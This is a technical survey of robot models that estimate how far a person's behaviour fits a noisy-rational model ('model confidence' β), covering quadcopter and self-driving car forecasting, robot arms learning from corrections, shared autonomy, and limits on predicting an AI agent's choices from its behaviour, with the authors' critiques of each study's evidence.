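When someone walks north or west, the robot infers the matching goal and becomes confident. No goal on the list explains a walk to the south-east, so nearly all the probability moves to the lowest β.

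In that last case the forecast becomes vague but is still not right. Twelve per cent is about what chance would give for one direction out of eight, and the forecast makes a turn back to the north slightly more likely, at 13%. Estimating β protects the robot from a bad forecast, but extending the line she has been walking along would predict her better.

It also protects the robot from a hasty conclusion about her goal. At β = 10, a single step north multiplies the odds of the north goal over the west one by about 22,000. At β = 0.05 it multiplies them by 1.05. While confidence is low, the robot learns almost nothing about where she is going, which is right if the model it would be learning from has stopped working. (A detour that happens to point at another goal on the list would be a different matter, since the model would seem to fit.)

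A full table of probabilities is practical when the unknown quantities have only a few possible values. For quantities with more, Fisac and colleagues keep a running estimate, plug it into the model and update probabilities only for β. The quadcopter does this with the person's walking speed, averaging recent measurements. Fisac and colleagues also suggest that when confidence falls, the system could re-estimate parts of the model that take too much computation to update all the time.

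### From a forecast to a flight path

The planner first has to allow for the robot's errors, since wind can push a quadcopter off its planned path. An earlier method, FaSTrack, computes in advance the furthest the quadcopter can stray, given a limit on the strength of disturbances. For each point on a possible route, the planner draws a rectangle that covers this margin and a 30-centimetre zone for the person. It then adds up the forecast probability that she will be inside the rectangle when the robot gets there. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner drops that point and every route that continues through it.

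In the worked example, for a robot one step to the walker's left, the estimated risk would be 0.5% while she walked straight, which is within the limit. Her sideways step would raise the estimate to 11% and force the robot to replan, and the spot would become acceptable again five steps later. Whatever she did, the estimate would stay at about 0.004% with β fixed at 10 and at 12% with β fixed at 0.05.

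The planner applies the 1% limit to each moment of the flight separately, so the chance of a collision somewhere along the route may be a good deal higher than the chance at the worst moment. If the walker has a 0.9% chance of being in the way at each of five moments, the total risk is between 0.9% and 4.5%, depending on how much those five chances overlap. The planner uses 0.9% and accepts the route. Calculating the total would mean considering every path she might take, which is too slow to do in flight.

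Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this errs towards optimism. They argue that the robot replans constantly and can abandon a route as soon as the risk rises. This is a reasonable defence when the risk develops slowly, but a weaker one when the person moves four times as fast as the robot. They still promise collision-free flights "with arbitrarily high probability". A longer article by much the same team, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), says that this holds "to a good approximation", which is the better description. In both versions, the probability is only as accurate as the forecast used to calculate it.

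### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three situations, which gave 48 paths. They replayed each path in a simulation while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space, and measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long the crossing took. They compared a quadcopter that inferred β with one that kept β fixed at 0.05 and one that kept it fixed at 10.

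In the first situation, the robot's model was complete, with a known goal and a clear floor, and all three robots did about equally well. Fisac and colleagues had expected the robot with β = 0.05 to be slower because it had no confidence in a correct forecast, but it was not. Estimating β did no harm here, although the robot that did so started out unsure and had to gain confidence during the walk.

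The second situation added the spill. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two robots came closer. It also reached its destination sooner than either of them, even though being cautious usually takes longer.

In the third, people walked to two goals on the robot's list and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. The three robots kept similar distances from the people, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds faster than the others.

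The robot with β = 10 came too close to someone avoiding a spill because it kept predicting that she would walk through the coffee. The robot with β = 0.05 also came too close. The paper does not explain why, but the 1% limit may be partly responsible. If a forecast is spread evenly over the whole floor, which is 3.66 metres square, a 30-centimetre square has a probability of 0.7%. A planner that adds less than about 7 centimetres for its own errors would then treat everywhere as safe, while one that adds more would treat nowhere as safe. Whether a very vague forecast leads to cautious flying therefore depends on how the limit and the margins compare.

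The choice of comparisons also favors the method. Fisac and colleagues chose 0.05 and 10 as opposite extremes, to show what goes wrong at each end. They did not test a moderate value such as 1, or one fitted to earlier walks, and either might have closed much of the gap. The test also measured the robot's behavior rather than the accuracy of the forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence that the method predicts people better.

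A replayed walker cannot respond to the robot, which matches the model's assumption that she ignores it and leaves it to keep clear. Fisac and colleagues argue that real people who step out of the way will only make things safer. That is often true, but two parties trying to avoid each other can also pick the same side, as people sometimes do in a narrow corridor. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a comparison of methods.

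### Everywhere she could be

The longer article also connects the forecasts to reachability analysis, which finds every place an agent could reach in a given time. In a workshop talk with the same title, Bajcsy (2019) illustrated this with growing circles around a walker. Someone who walks at 1 metre per second can be anywhere within 2 metres of her starting point after two seconds. A robot that stayed outside the circle would be safe without knowing anything about her goals. But if she started in the middle of the quadcopter's room, the two-second circle would leave only the corners free.

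Every forecast lies inside this circle. A high β concentrates the probability in a thin strip towards the goal, while a low β spreads it over much more of the circle. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say the aim is to use the model's structure while it explains her movements and to degrade gracefully when it doesn't.

Another option lies between probabilities and the full circle. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) drop the actions that the current beliefs make very unlikely, treat the rest as equally possible, and compute everywhere she could get to using them. In one of their examples, the robot models her as heading for one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. Since she favours neither, watching her does not settle which goal she has. A probabilistic forecast depends on exactly how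 likely each direction is under the wrong model. The set of possible places depends much less on those probabilities, because they only determine which actions are dropped.

This robustness makes the predictions more conservative than the full probabilistic forecast, though still far less conservative than the full circle. The method also takes much less computation than that forecast. An engineer can use the same calculation to check the predictor before a flight. It shows how long the robot could take to find the walker's true goal if it starts with the wrong belief.

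### More people, and people who avoid each other

Predicting several people's movements properly takes a lot of computation because each person's path depends on the others'. In Bajcsy's talk, a grid with 1,000 positions in each direction requires a million cells for one walker and a trillion for two considered together.

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, use model confidence to avoid most of this work. They predict each person separately, as though the others were not there. That model is false whenever two people's paths cross. But when they step round each other, each appears to deviate from the straight path to a goal, the estimate of β falls and both forecasts widen. The robots then keep further away, without anything in the model about how people avoid one another. (At one point the paper describes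 this as a *higher* β, but by its own formula the value is lower.)

They demonstrated this with two quadcopters and two volunteers. As the volunteers passed each other, the forecasts widened and one of the robots waited until they had gone by. In a larger simulation, five robots and ten pedestrians crossed a 25-by-20-metre part of the Berkeley campus, and every robot reached its goal. Forecasting two seconds ahead took about 0.15 seconds per person. Neither demonstration included a rival method, so they show that the shortcut can work but not how much worse it performs than a proper model of how people interact.

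### Particles on a graphics processor

A forecast that takes 0.15 seconds per person to compute is somewhat out of date by the time it is ready. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot coming the other way at 1 metre per second get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second. They say the robots in the earlier demonstrations had to move slowly because their predictions were slow.

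Their method infers β and the goal jointly, using the same update as Fisac and colleagues, but replaces the full calculation of the forecast with random samples:

1. Make 8,192 copies of the person's current position, called particles.
2. Give each particle a β and a goal, drawn at random according to the current probabilities.
3. At each step, draw an action for each particle from the Boltzmann formula and move the particle.
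4. Count how many particles fall in each cell of a grid, after some smoothing, to get the probability that the person will be there.

The particles don't affect one another, so a graphics processor can move them all at once. A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds. Lu and colleagues describe this as 300 times faster than an ordinary processor, but the ordinary processor was running uncompiled Python code. With compiled code, it took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself made the forecast about 29 times faster. Without compilation, the graphics processor was the slowest option.

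The system makes fewer forecasts per second as the number of people rises. In the experiments with a real robot, it made 45 a second for two people and 11 for five, partly because it was also running other software and considering more goals.

The experiments took place in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. A wheeled robot patrolled between fixed points while people walked to randomly assigned places. The robot had only a list of their possible goals. With five people and a planner that searched for complete routes, replanning ten times a second, the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a planner that looked only a few seconds ahead, replanning thirty times a second, it reached its top speed of 1.1 metres per second, several times faster than the quadcopter's planned flight. It also responded noticeably faster in this second setup when a person turned towards a different goal.

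At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because their combined forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by ruling out fast movements for anyone the camera detected standing still. They also reset a person's probabilities to an even split after the person reached a goal and left it, which discards old evidence once it is clearly no longer relevant. Both changes add knowledge about people to the model, whereas lower confidence alone would have made the crowding worse.

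Their planner also allowed more risk than the quadcopter's. It added a large penalty only where the probability of a collision reached 10%, while the quadcopter's limit was 1%.

Lu and colleagues report some near-misses between the robot and people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. Some forecasts went straight through obstacles. People also often changed their path because of the robot, which the replayed walkers could never do. They don't count the near-misses or compare the robot with one that used a fixed β. Their work shows that a robot can estimate β and goals fast enough to move among five people, but not how much safety the estimate of β adds.

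### Estimating how far ahead a partner thinks

Many systems still update only their estimate of the goal while a person acts. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), for instance, describes software that helps a user steer a cursor to a target. The software uses a noisy-rational model of the user with its own β, but its designers calibrated it beforehand on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. If a user's hand began to tire, such a model would have no direct way to detect the change.

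In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) estimate something like β during the task. A person and a robot steer the same system, and the unknown is how deeply the person reasons about the robot. The robot considers five types of partner. The simplest acts as though the robot were not there, and each of the others plans a best response to a robot that expects its partner to be the previous type.

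Every 0.06 seconds, the robot compares how the system actually moved with how it would have moved under each type. It adds up each type's errors over time and gives higher probabilities to the types with smaller totals. Before adding the latest error, it can multiply the old total by a forgetting factor, which serves the same purpose as the quadcopter's smoothing. With a factor of 0.9, an error from ten intervals ago would count for about a third as much as a new one. In their main test, Ascencio Trejo and colleagues set the factor to 1, which means no forgetting, so the test doesn't show how well the robot would adapt to a partner who changed.

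That test used three simulated partners, each of which switched at random between the five types in fixed proportions. The robot's estimate started at a KL divergence of 0.43 to 0.47 from the true proportions. After eight seconds, the divergence was 0.002 for one partner and about 0.04 for the other two.

The robot then chose the action with the lowest expected cost over all five types. Its total cost was 40% lower than when it responded only to the likeliest type, and 28% lower than when it averaged its prepared responses to all of them. Much of the reduction came from the robot doing less: its own effort fell to 26, from 182 and 122 under the other two rules, while the simulated person's effort rose to 68, from 65 and 62. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the person wanted active help or minimal intervention.

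The five probabilities always add up to 1, so a partner who behaved like none of the five types would still come out as some mixture of them. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues state this limit. The quadcopter's list of β values covers this situation. At the lowest value, the formula makes every step about equally likely, so the quadcopter can assign more probability to that value when the walker does something that no goal explains.

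## A robot arm pushed by hand: what low confidence shows and what it misses

The quadcopter used β only to decide how far to trust its forecasts, so a false assumption did no harm once the walker had passed. A robot that learns its task from people can keep acting on a false conclusion. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup while a person stands next to it. She pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot can represent a preference about the cup's height above the table, but not one about distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so a standard learner concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table and carries it lower from then on.

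Height above the table is one of the robot's features, the aspects of a movement that it can care about. The robot gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features along a path, and chooses the path with the lowest total cost. After a push, a standard learner changes the weights by this rule:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If the push reduces the total height along the path by 2, the weight on height rises by 2α, which penalizes high paths more. The rule treats every change in a feature, including side effects, as something the person wanted.

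### Estimating β from one push

In principle, the robot could infer β and the weights together, as the quadcopter did with β and the walker's goal. But the weights are continuous, which makes this too slow while somebody is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how much effort the person would have wasted if she had wanted the resulting change in features.

Let u be her push, u* the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and k the number of dimensions a push can have. If people choose pushes by the Boltzmann formula and effort is the squared size of the push, the log probability of u is, apart from a constant,

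(k/2) log β − β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

The first term grows with β because a higher β concentrates the probability around the gentlest push. The second term lowers the total in proportion to the wasted effort. The sum is largest at

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose a push has three dimensions and the robot's only feature is height. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways has a squared size of 10. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared size of 1. The difference is 9, so β is 3/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.17. For a push of 3 units down and half a unit sideways, the difference is only 0.25, so β is 6. On the real arm, a push is a set of torques on the joints, and an optimiser searches for u*.

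To find out which values of β suggest a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm as it carried a cup. They told each person to correct the distance from the table, the distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. The estimates were close to zero when the relevant feature was missing, and higher and more varied when it was present (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a standard learner would have learned something false from them.

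With these two sets of estimates, the robot can work out the probability that its features explain a new push. It then multiplies α by this probability, so the push has its full effect when the probability is 1 and less effect as the probability falls, down to none at 0.

### Twelve people correct the robot

In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the standard learner and the one that estimated β, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The experimenters showed participants the path to teach, so everyone had the same goal.

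Bobu and colleagues measured regret, here the difference in feature values between that path and the one the robot took. They also measured how far the weights moved during learning, since the weights move back and forth when a robot learns false lessons and then has to unlearn them.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No clear difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
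| Movement of the weights | No clear difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning, which included having to undo their own corrections, when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not clearly rate either robot as better at understanding or completing the task. This is expected because a low β can stop the robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot supply the missing feature.

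The method performed about as well as the standard learner when the feature was there, which suggests that it doesn't just make the robot learn less from every push. With 12 people, though, a small disadvantage could have gone unnoticed. The test was also fairly favourable to the method, because the pushes used to calibrate it had included corrections of table distance and cup angle. Other kinds of correction might produce different values of β.

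### A wrong goal that fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer article, applies the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement. The robot could update β and the weights jointly because it didn't need to respond quickly. It used nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations in each of four situations.

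| What people were trying to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with a high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No particular goal, with a low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, avoiding the laptop, with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a typical demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

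In the third situation, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot misinterpreted these paths with high confidence, so its β did not reveal the error. If somebody then moved the laptop, nothing the robot had learned would keep it away from the person. Other people's paths went close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

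The fourth situation shows the opposite error. The robot added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best-scoring movement went straight down to the table and then along it. People lowered the cup gradually instead, which the robot scored as a poor attempt. The low β came from how the designers had defined the feature, even though the right goal was on the robot's list.

Bobu and colleagues consider the missed cases perhaps their method's biggest limitation. A person may want something the robot cannot represent, but if one of the robot's hypotheses explains the behaviour fairly well, the remaining mismatch looks like slight noise. Giving the robot more hypotheses makes this more likely, because there are more wrong ones that might fit. They suggest collecting more data from more varied situations to address this.

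One way to get variety is to change the scene instead of the robot's movement. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table edge. In their method, the robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the objects, so only the objects can explain the change. They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup next to it. Every model trained on corrections of the arm learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When only the laptop moved, one model learned roughly the right preference, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers produced all the data themselves, so they have not yet shown that ordinary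 users would edit scenes helpfully.

### The snack and the meal with β estimated

The same problem arises with the agent that chose between a snack and a meal. It valued the meal more, but it discounted the future steeply and took the snack whenever the snack was close. An observer who ignored discounting and fixed β at 1 became almost certain that the agent preferred snacks.

Suppose the observer now allows β to be either 0.1 or 1, with equal prior probability, and updates β and the goal together. The agent takes three nearby snacks. Both options then move 9 steps further away, and the agent chooses the meal every time.

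| Choices so far | Probability that β = 0.1 | Forecast of a meal, β estimated | Forecast of a meal, β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 snacks | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| 3 snacks, 1 meal | 88% | 41% | 2% |
| 3 snacks, 2 meals | 99% | 48% | 4% |
| 3 snacks, 3 meals | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 snacks, 4 meals | Almost 100% | 52% | 96% |

During the three snacks, the estimate of β does not reveal that the model is wrong. The probability that β = 1 rises from 50% to 77%, because a preference for snacks explains the choices very well. As with the laptop, inferring the wrong goal hides the misfit until conditions change.

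The warning comes only after the first meal. Before that, the observer gives the meal a probability of 12%. This is better than 2%, but only because three snacks have not yet removed the observer's initial doubt about β. After ten snacks, the probability that β = 0.1 would be below 1%. A meal would then raise it to just 14%, and the observer would give another meal a probability of 7%. A long run of success in one kind of situation therefore delays the warning, unless the observer gradually discounts old evidence, as the quadcopter did.

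After its confidence drops, the observer that estimates β settles on forecasts near 50%, even though the agent is perfectly predictable at this distance. The observer with β fixed at 1 recovers first and forecasts the fifth and later meals better. With β estimated, it would take 19 meals in a row before β = 1 became likelier than β = 0.1 again. However, the fixed-β observer would again fail to anticipate the agent choosing a nearby snack.

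We can compare the forecasts by log loss, which here is the sum of −ln of the probability given to each of the seven actual choices. The total is 12.8 with β fixed and 5.7 with β estimated. Forecasting 50% every time would give 4.9, so estimating β removed most of the excess loss but still left the observer doing slightly worse than that.

### Finding out what went wrong

A low β doesn't show why the model failed. Several explanations fit the three snacks and the first meal, and they lead to different forecasts.

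| Explanation | Next choice, snack 1 step away | Next choice, both far away |
|---|---|---|
| The agent discounts steeply | Snack | Meal |
| It prefers snacks but wrongly thought they had run out, and now knows better | Snack | Snack |
| It has come to prefer meals | Meal | Meal |
| It chooses carelessly | Either | Either |

These are mistakes about the agent's planning, beliefs, goal and noise. The formula with β = 0.1 describes only the careless agent, so the observer predicts what that agent would do, whichever explanation is true. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a failure of the Boltzmann model.

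Giving each feature its own β narrows the problem down but does not solve it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop and someone who forgot about it while keeping the cup upright may therefore give identical demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, says which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. This recovered people's preferences better than asking about random features or just collecting more data.

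When the robot lacks the feature, it can ask a person to teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people guide an arm from positions where the missing feature was strong to positions where it was weak. For instance, a person could teach the robot about a laptop by starting with the arm directly above the laptop and moving it away. The robot needed less data this way than with a method that learned from demonstrations of the whole task, and what it learned applied better to new situations.

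A robot that shares control with a person can also respond to low confidence by helping less. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated an arm that a user steers with a keyboard. The robot blends the user's commands with its own, and the user's share of control is 1 or 1/β, whichever is smaller, so the user has a quarter of the control at β = 4 and all of it at β = 1 or below.

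In one test, the arm moved towards a place that was not one of the robot's two listed goals. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to almost 1, because the other explained the movement even worse. If the robot had helped in proportion to that probability, it would have taken over completely and steered to the wrong place. But β stayed low for both goals, so under the new rule the user would have kept full control.

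Zurek and colleagues' robot then asks for demonstrations and adds a new goal to its list, so it can help with that goal too. This makes sense if a missing goal caused the low β. But if the user was just confused by the controls, the robot might learn a goal that nobody has.

### Relying less on exact probabilities

A robot can plan from the start for more of what a person might do, instead of waiting for a surprise. Bansal and colleagues do this by dropping only the actions whose probability is below a threshold, δ.

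In the example of the walker who passes between two goals, the robot models her direction as a bell curve centred on her goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the goals are 45 degrees to her left and right, walking straight ahead has a probability density of 0.31 per radian under either goal. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot therefore still treats that direction as possible, whatever probability it assigns to each goal. In simulation, a robot that used the full probabilities collided with the walker, while one that used a threshold avoided her. The team also demonstrated the method with a wheeled robot and a real person.

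The method guarantees that the predicted area contains every place she could reach through actions with a probability of at least δ given her true goal, provided the robot's current beliefs also give each of those actions a probability of at least δ. Someone who steps around a spill may break this condition. Under the same bell curve, a step at right angles to her only known goal has a density of 0.07, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 would both exclude it.

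A threshold of 0.05 would include the step, but the robot would then have to keep out of more of the room. Using a threshold also discards how likely each place in that area is, so the robot cannot cut across a corner that she will almost certainly not visit. The caution can last for some time. Bansal and colleagues calculated how long a robot could take to correct a false belief. Their robot began 90% sure that a person was moving at random, when she was walking nearly straight. It would need between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth, depending on how clearly her steps revealed it. Until then, a safe plan has to allow for both kinds of behaviour.

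### Confidence in a predictor that does not plan

Model confidence can also be used with a predictor that has no model of goals. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) applied it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how drivers will steer and accelerate. The network learns from recorded traffic and uses the map and the recent movements of nearby cars, without inferring what a driver wants. Its forecast for each control is a bell curve, and they divide the variance by β. The forecast is unchanged at β = 1, while at 0.03, their lowest value, its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large.

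The update compares how well the narrow and wide curves predicted what the driver just did. For a single control, an action 3 standard deviations from the forecast multiplies the odds in favour of the wide curve by about 14. The self-driving car then computes everywhere the other car could reach in the next three seconds, and brakes if its own path crosses that area. This calculation is normally too slow to repeat whenever β changes, so Nakamura and Bansal trained another network in advance to give the answer for any range of controls. A collision check took about 0.004 seconds.

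They tested the method in simulation on two scenes from recorded traffic. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the far-right lane. In the other, a driver went past a stop sign too early while the cars nearby stayed still. The self-driving car was approaching at 21 metres per second.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when it detected the danger, β fixed at 1 | Same distance, β estimated |
|---|---|---|
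| U-turn | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

With β estimated, the car stopped before the line in both scenes using less than half its maximum braking, whereas with the original forecasts it braked fully and still crashed. The alarm again came only after the other driver had done something unexpected, but the two extra seconds of warning gave the car enough time to stop.

Even the widest forecasts leave out many possible manoeuvres. To keep the predicted area manageable, the system considers only the middle 7.5% of the probability for each control. At full confidence, that covers actions within 0.09 standard deviations of the centre. At the lowest confidence, it covers actions within 0.54 of the original standard deviations, which still leaves out 59% of the probability in the original forecast. A wider range would protect against more manoeuvres, but Nakamura and Bansal warn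 that it could make the car too cautious, because the calculation lets the other driver use the most extreme permitted controls for the whole three seconds.

They picked the two scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both without being overly cautious. They did not measure how often the same settings would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

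## A medical AI with unknown beliefs: limits on predicting even a rational agent

The self-driving car could detect a poor forecast only after another driver did something unexpected. It would be better to know in advance which forecasts about a new situation are reliable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work this out for an agent with none of the faults described so far. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its world model. The observer knows the agent's utility function, and the world model matches everything that happens in the environment where the agent trained. Even so, the agent's choices in a changed environment can be impossible to predict.

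The example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure, which is either low or high, is also linked to recovery. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high.

### Two world models that fit the same data

The AI has learned these figures from its training environment exactly:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
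|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Low | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| All patients | 100% | 40% | 60% |

B is the better treatment overall, so the AI recommends it. But the figures don't show what would happen to the patients with low blood pressure if a drug raised it. They might then do as well as the patients whose blood pressure was already high, or they might not if some hidden factor, such as fitness, affects both blood pressure and recovery.

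Bellot and colleagues give two world models that reproduce every figure in the table and disagree about those patients.

| World model | Low-pressure patients who would recover once the drug raised it | All patients who would recover | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None with A, two thirds with B | 20% with A, 80% with B | B |
| Second | All with A, none with B | 80% with A, 40% with B | A |

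An observer could watch the AI treat patients in the original hospital for years without learning which of these world models it has. The two pilots who differed only in how long they expected a higher fall to take posed the same problem, but they also misjudged gravity, whereas the AI has made no mistake about anything it has seen.

### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* if, for every action it could take, its probabilities for the recorded variables match the real ones in the training environment. They use the world model, a set of equations, to represent the agent's choices, and make no claim about what happens inside the system. Grounding is demanding because it covers even actions the agent rarely takes, and the observer needs data on those actions too. If the AI had given everybody B, its records would not show how patients do with A, so Bellot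 and colleagues assume it tried every option some of the time.

The *preference gap* between two actions is the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, according to the agent's world model. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action because another action is better under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if only one action is left. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

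Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change fixes some variables at known values. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. In B's worst case, none of the patients with low blood pressure would recover after the second drug raised it, so only the 40% whose blood pressure was high anyway would recover. In A's best case, all of the patients with low blood pressure would recover, for a total of 80%. The preference gap for B over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap for A over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

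A lower bound of −0.4 means that the AI may consider B anything from 0.4 worse than A to 0.8 better, so it doesn't show that the AI prefers A. Raising the bound to −0.1 would narrow the range but leave both choices possible. Only a lower bound above zero rules out A, because B is then better under every world model the AI might have.

We can rewrite the bound to show where the uncertainty comes from. Let q be the share of training patients who already had high blood pressure, and g the advantage of B over A among them. The lowest possible gap is then

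qg − (1 − q)

The first term is what the observer knows, and the second assumes the worst case for all other patients. Here q is 0.4 and g is 0.5, which gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With the same g, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the training patients had had high blood pressure. If half or fewer had it, the bound could not rise above zero even if B cured every patient with high blood pressure and A cured none of them. More records from the same hospital would not help, because they would still lack information about patients in a condition that the hospital never put them in.

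### More hospitals, and vaguer changes

Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments, some of which already include part of the change. Suppose the second drug fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, and only 30% of patients in the original hospital have both at the new values. If B cures all of these patients and A cures half, the lowest possible gap in cure rate (B minus A) is 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55. If the AI also trained in a trial that fixed blood pressure alone, where 80% of patients already had the new heart rate and the cure rates were the same, the lowest possible gap is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the observer can rule out A. Under the theorem, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit for each action.

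Theorem 3 concerns a change of unknown nature. Suppose the AI learns that whatever determines blood pressure is different in a new hospital, but the observer does not know how. The AI might believe that only A would cure each new patient, or that only B would. The gap can then be as low as −1 in either direction, the lowest possible value, so the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the training data.

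Knowing something about the new patients helps the observer predict the AI. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% have high blood pressure, and both the AI and the observer know this. For patients with high blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues calculate that the gap is at least −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. They get these limits from their Theorem 4, which is not exact, so the AI might be more predictable than these limits imply.

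An observer may also want to know whether the AI believes that its choices harm anyone. Treatment B harms a patient, on one common definition, if that patient would have recovered with A but does not recover with B. No record shows what would have happened to the same person with the other treatment. In the original hospital, B cannot harm anyone with high blood pressure, because all of those patients recover with it. Of the 60% with low blood pressure, a third recover with A and a third with B, and the AI may believe that these are the same people or different people. It may therefore believe that B harms nobody or that it harms up to 20% of all patients. (The general formula printed in the paper uses the share who recover with B where it should use the share who don't. For patients with high blood pressure, it would give the impossible answer that B harms half of them.)

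Behaviour is even weaker evidence of what the AI believes about fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the person affected would have done equally well as a member of another group, and they prove that no one can tell from the AI's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

### When the assumptions hold only roughly

Bellot and colleagues also recalculate the bounds for the patients on the second drug under weaker assumptions.

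| Assumption about the AI | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded, but pursues a proxy that is 90% reliable | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any recorded event can differ from the true one by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these bounds by sampling many probability distributions close to the true one and taking the lowest result. Random sampling can miss the extremes, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

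In the third row, the AI has its own measure of health instead of the one the observer records. When a patient recovers by the recorded measure, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. This assumption covers only patients who recover, so the AI might count all the others as successes too. So even if the 90% were 100%, the bound for B over A would be −0.6, not −0.4. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1.

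The paper handles bounded rationality with a threshold, λ. The agent reliably avoids an action only if another is better by more than λ, so the lower bound on the better action's advantage has to exceed λ instead of zero. If 90% of the training patients had had high blood pressure, B's smallest possible advantage over A would be 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. An AI with λ = 0.2 would still be certain to choose B, but one with λ = 0.5 might choose either.

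Unlike this threshold, Boltzmann rationality never rules an action out. With a gap of 0.35 and β = 10, the Boltzmann formula gives A a probability of 3%. The threshold gives a firmer guarantee, but λ has to be at least as large as the worst mistake the agent might make. For the puzzle solver who wasted its only key, λ would have to be most of the gem's value, which would rule out very little.

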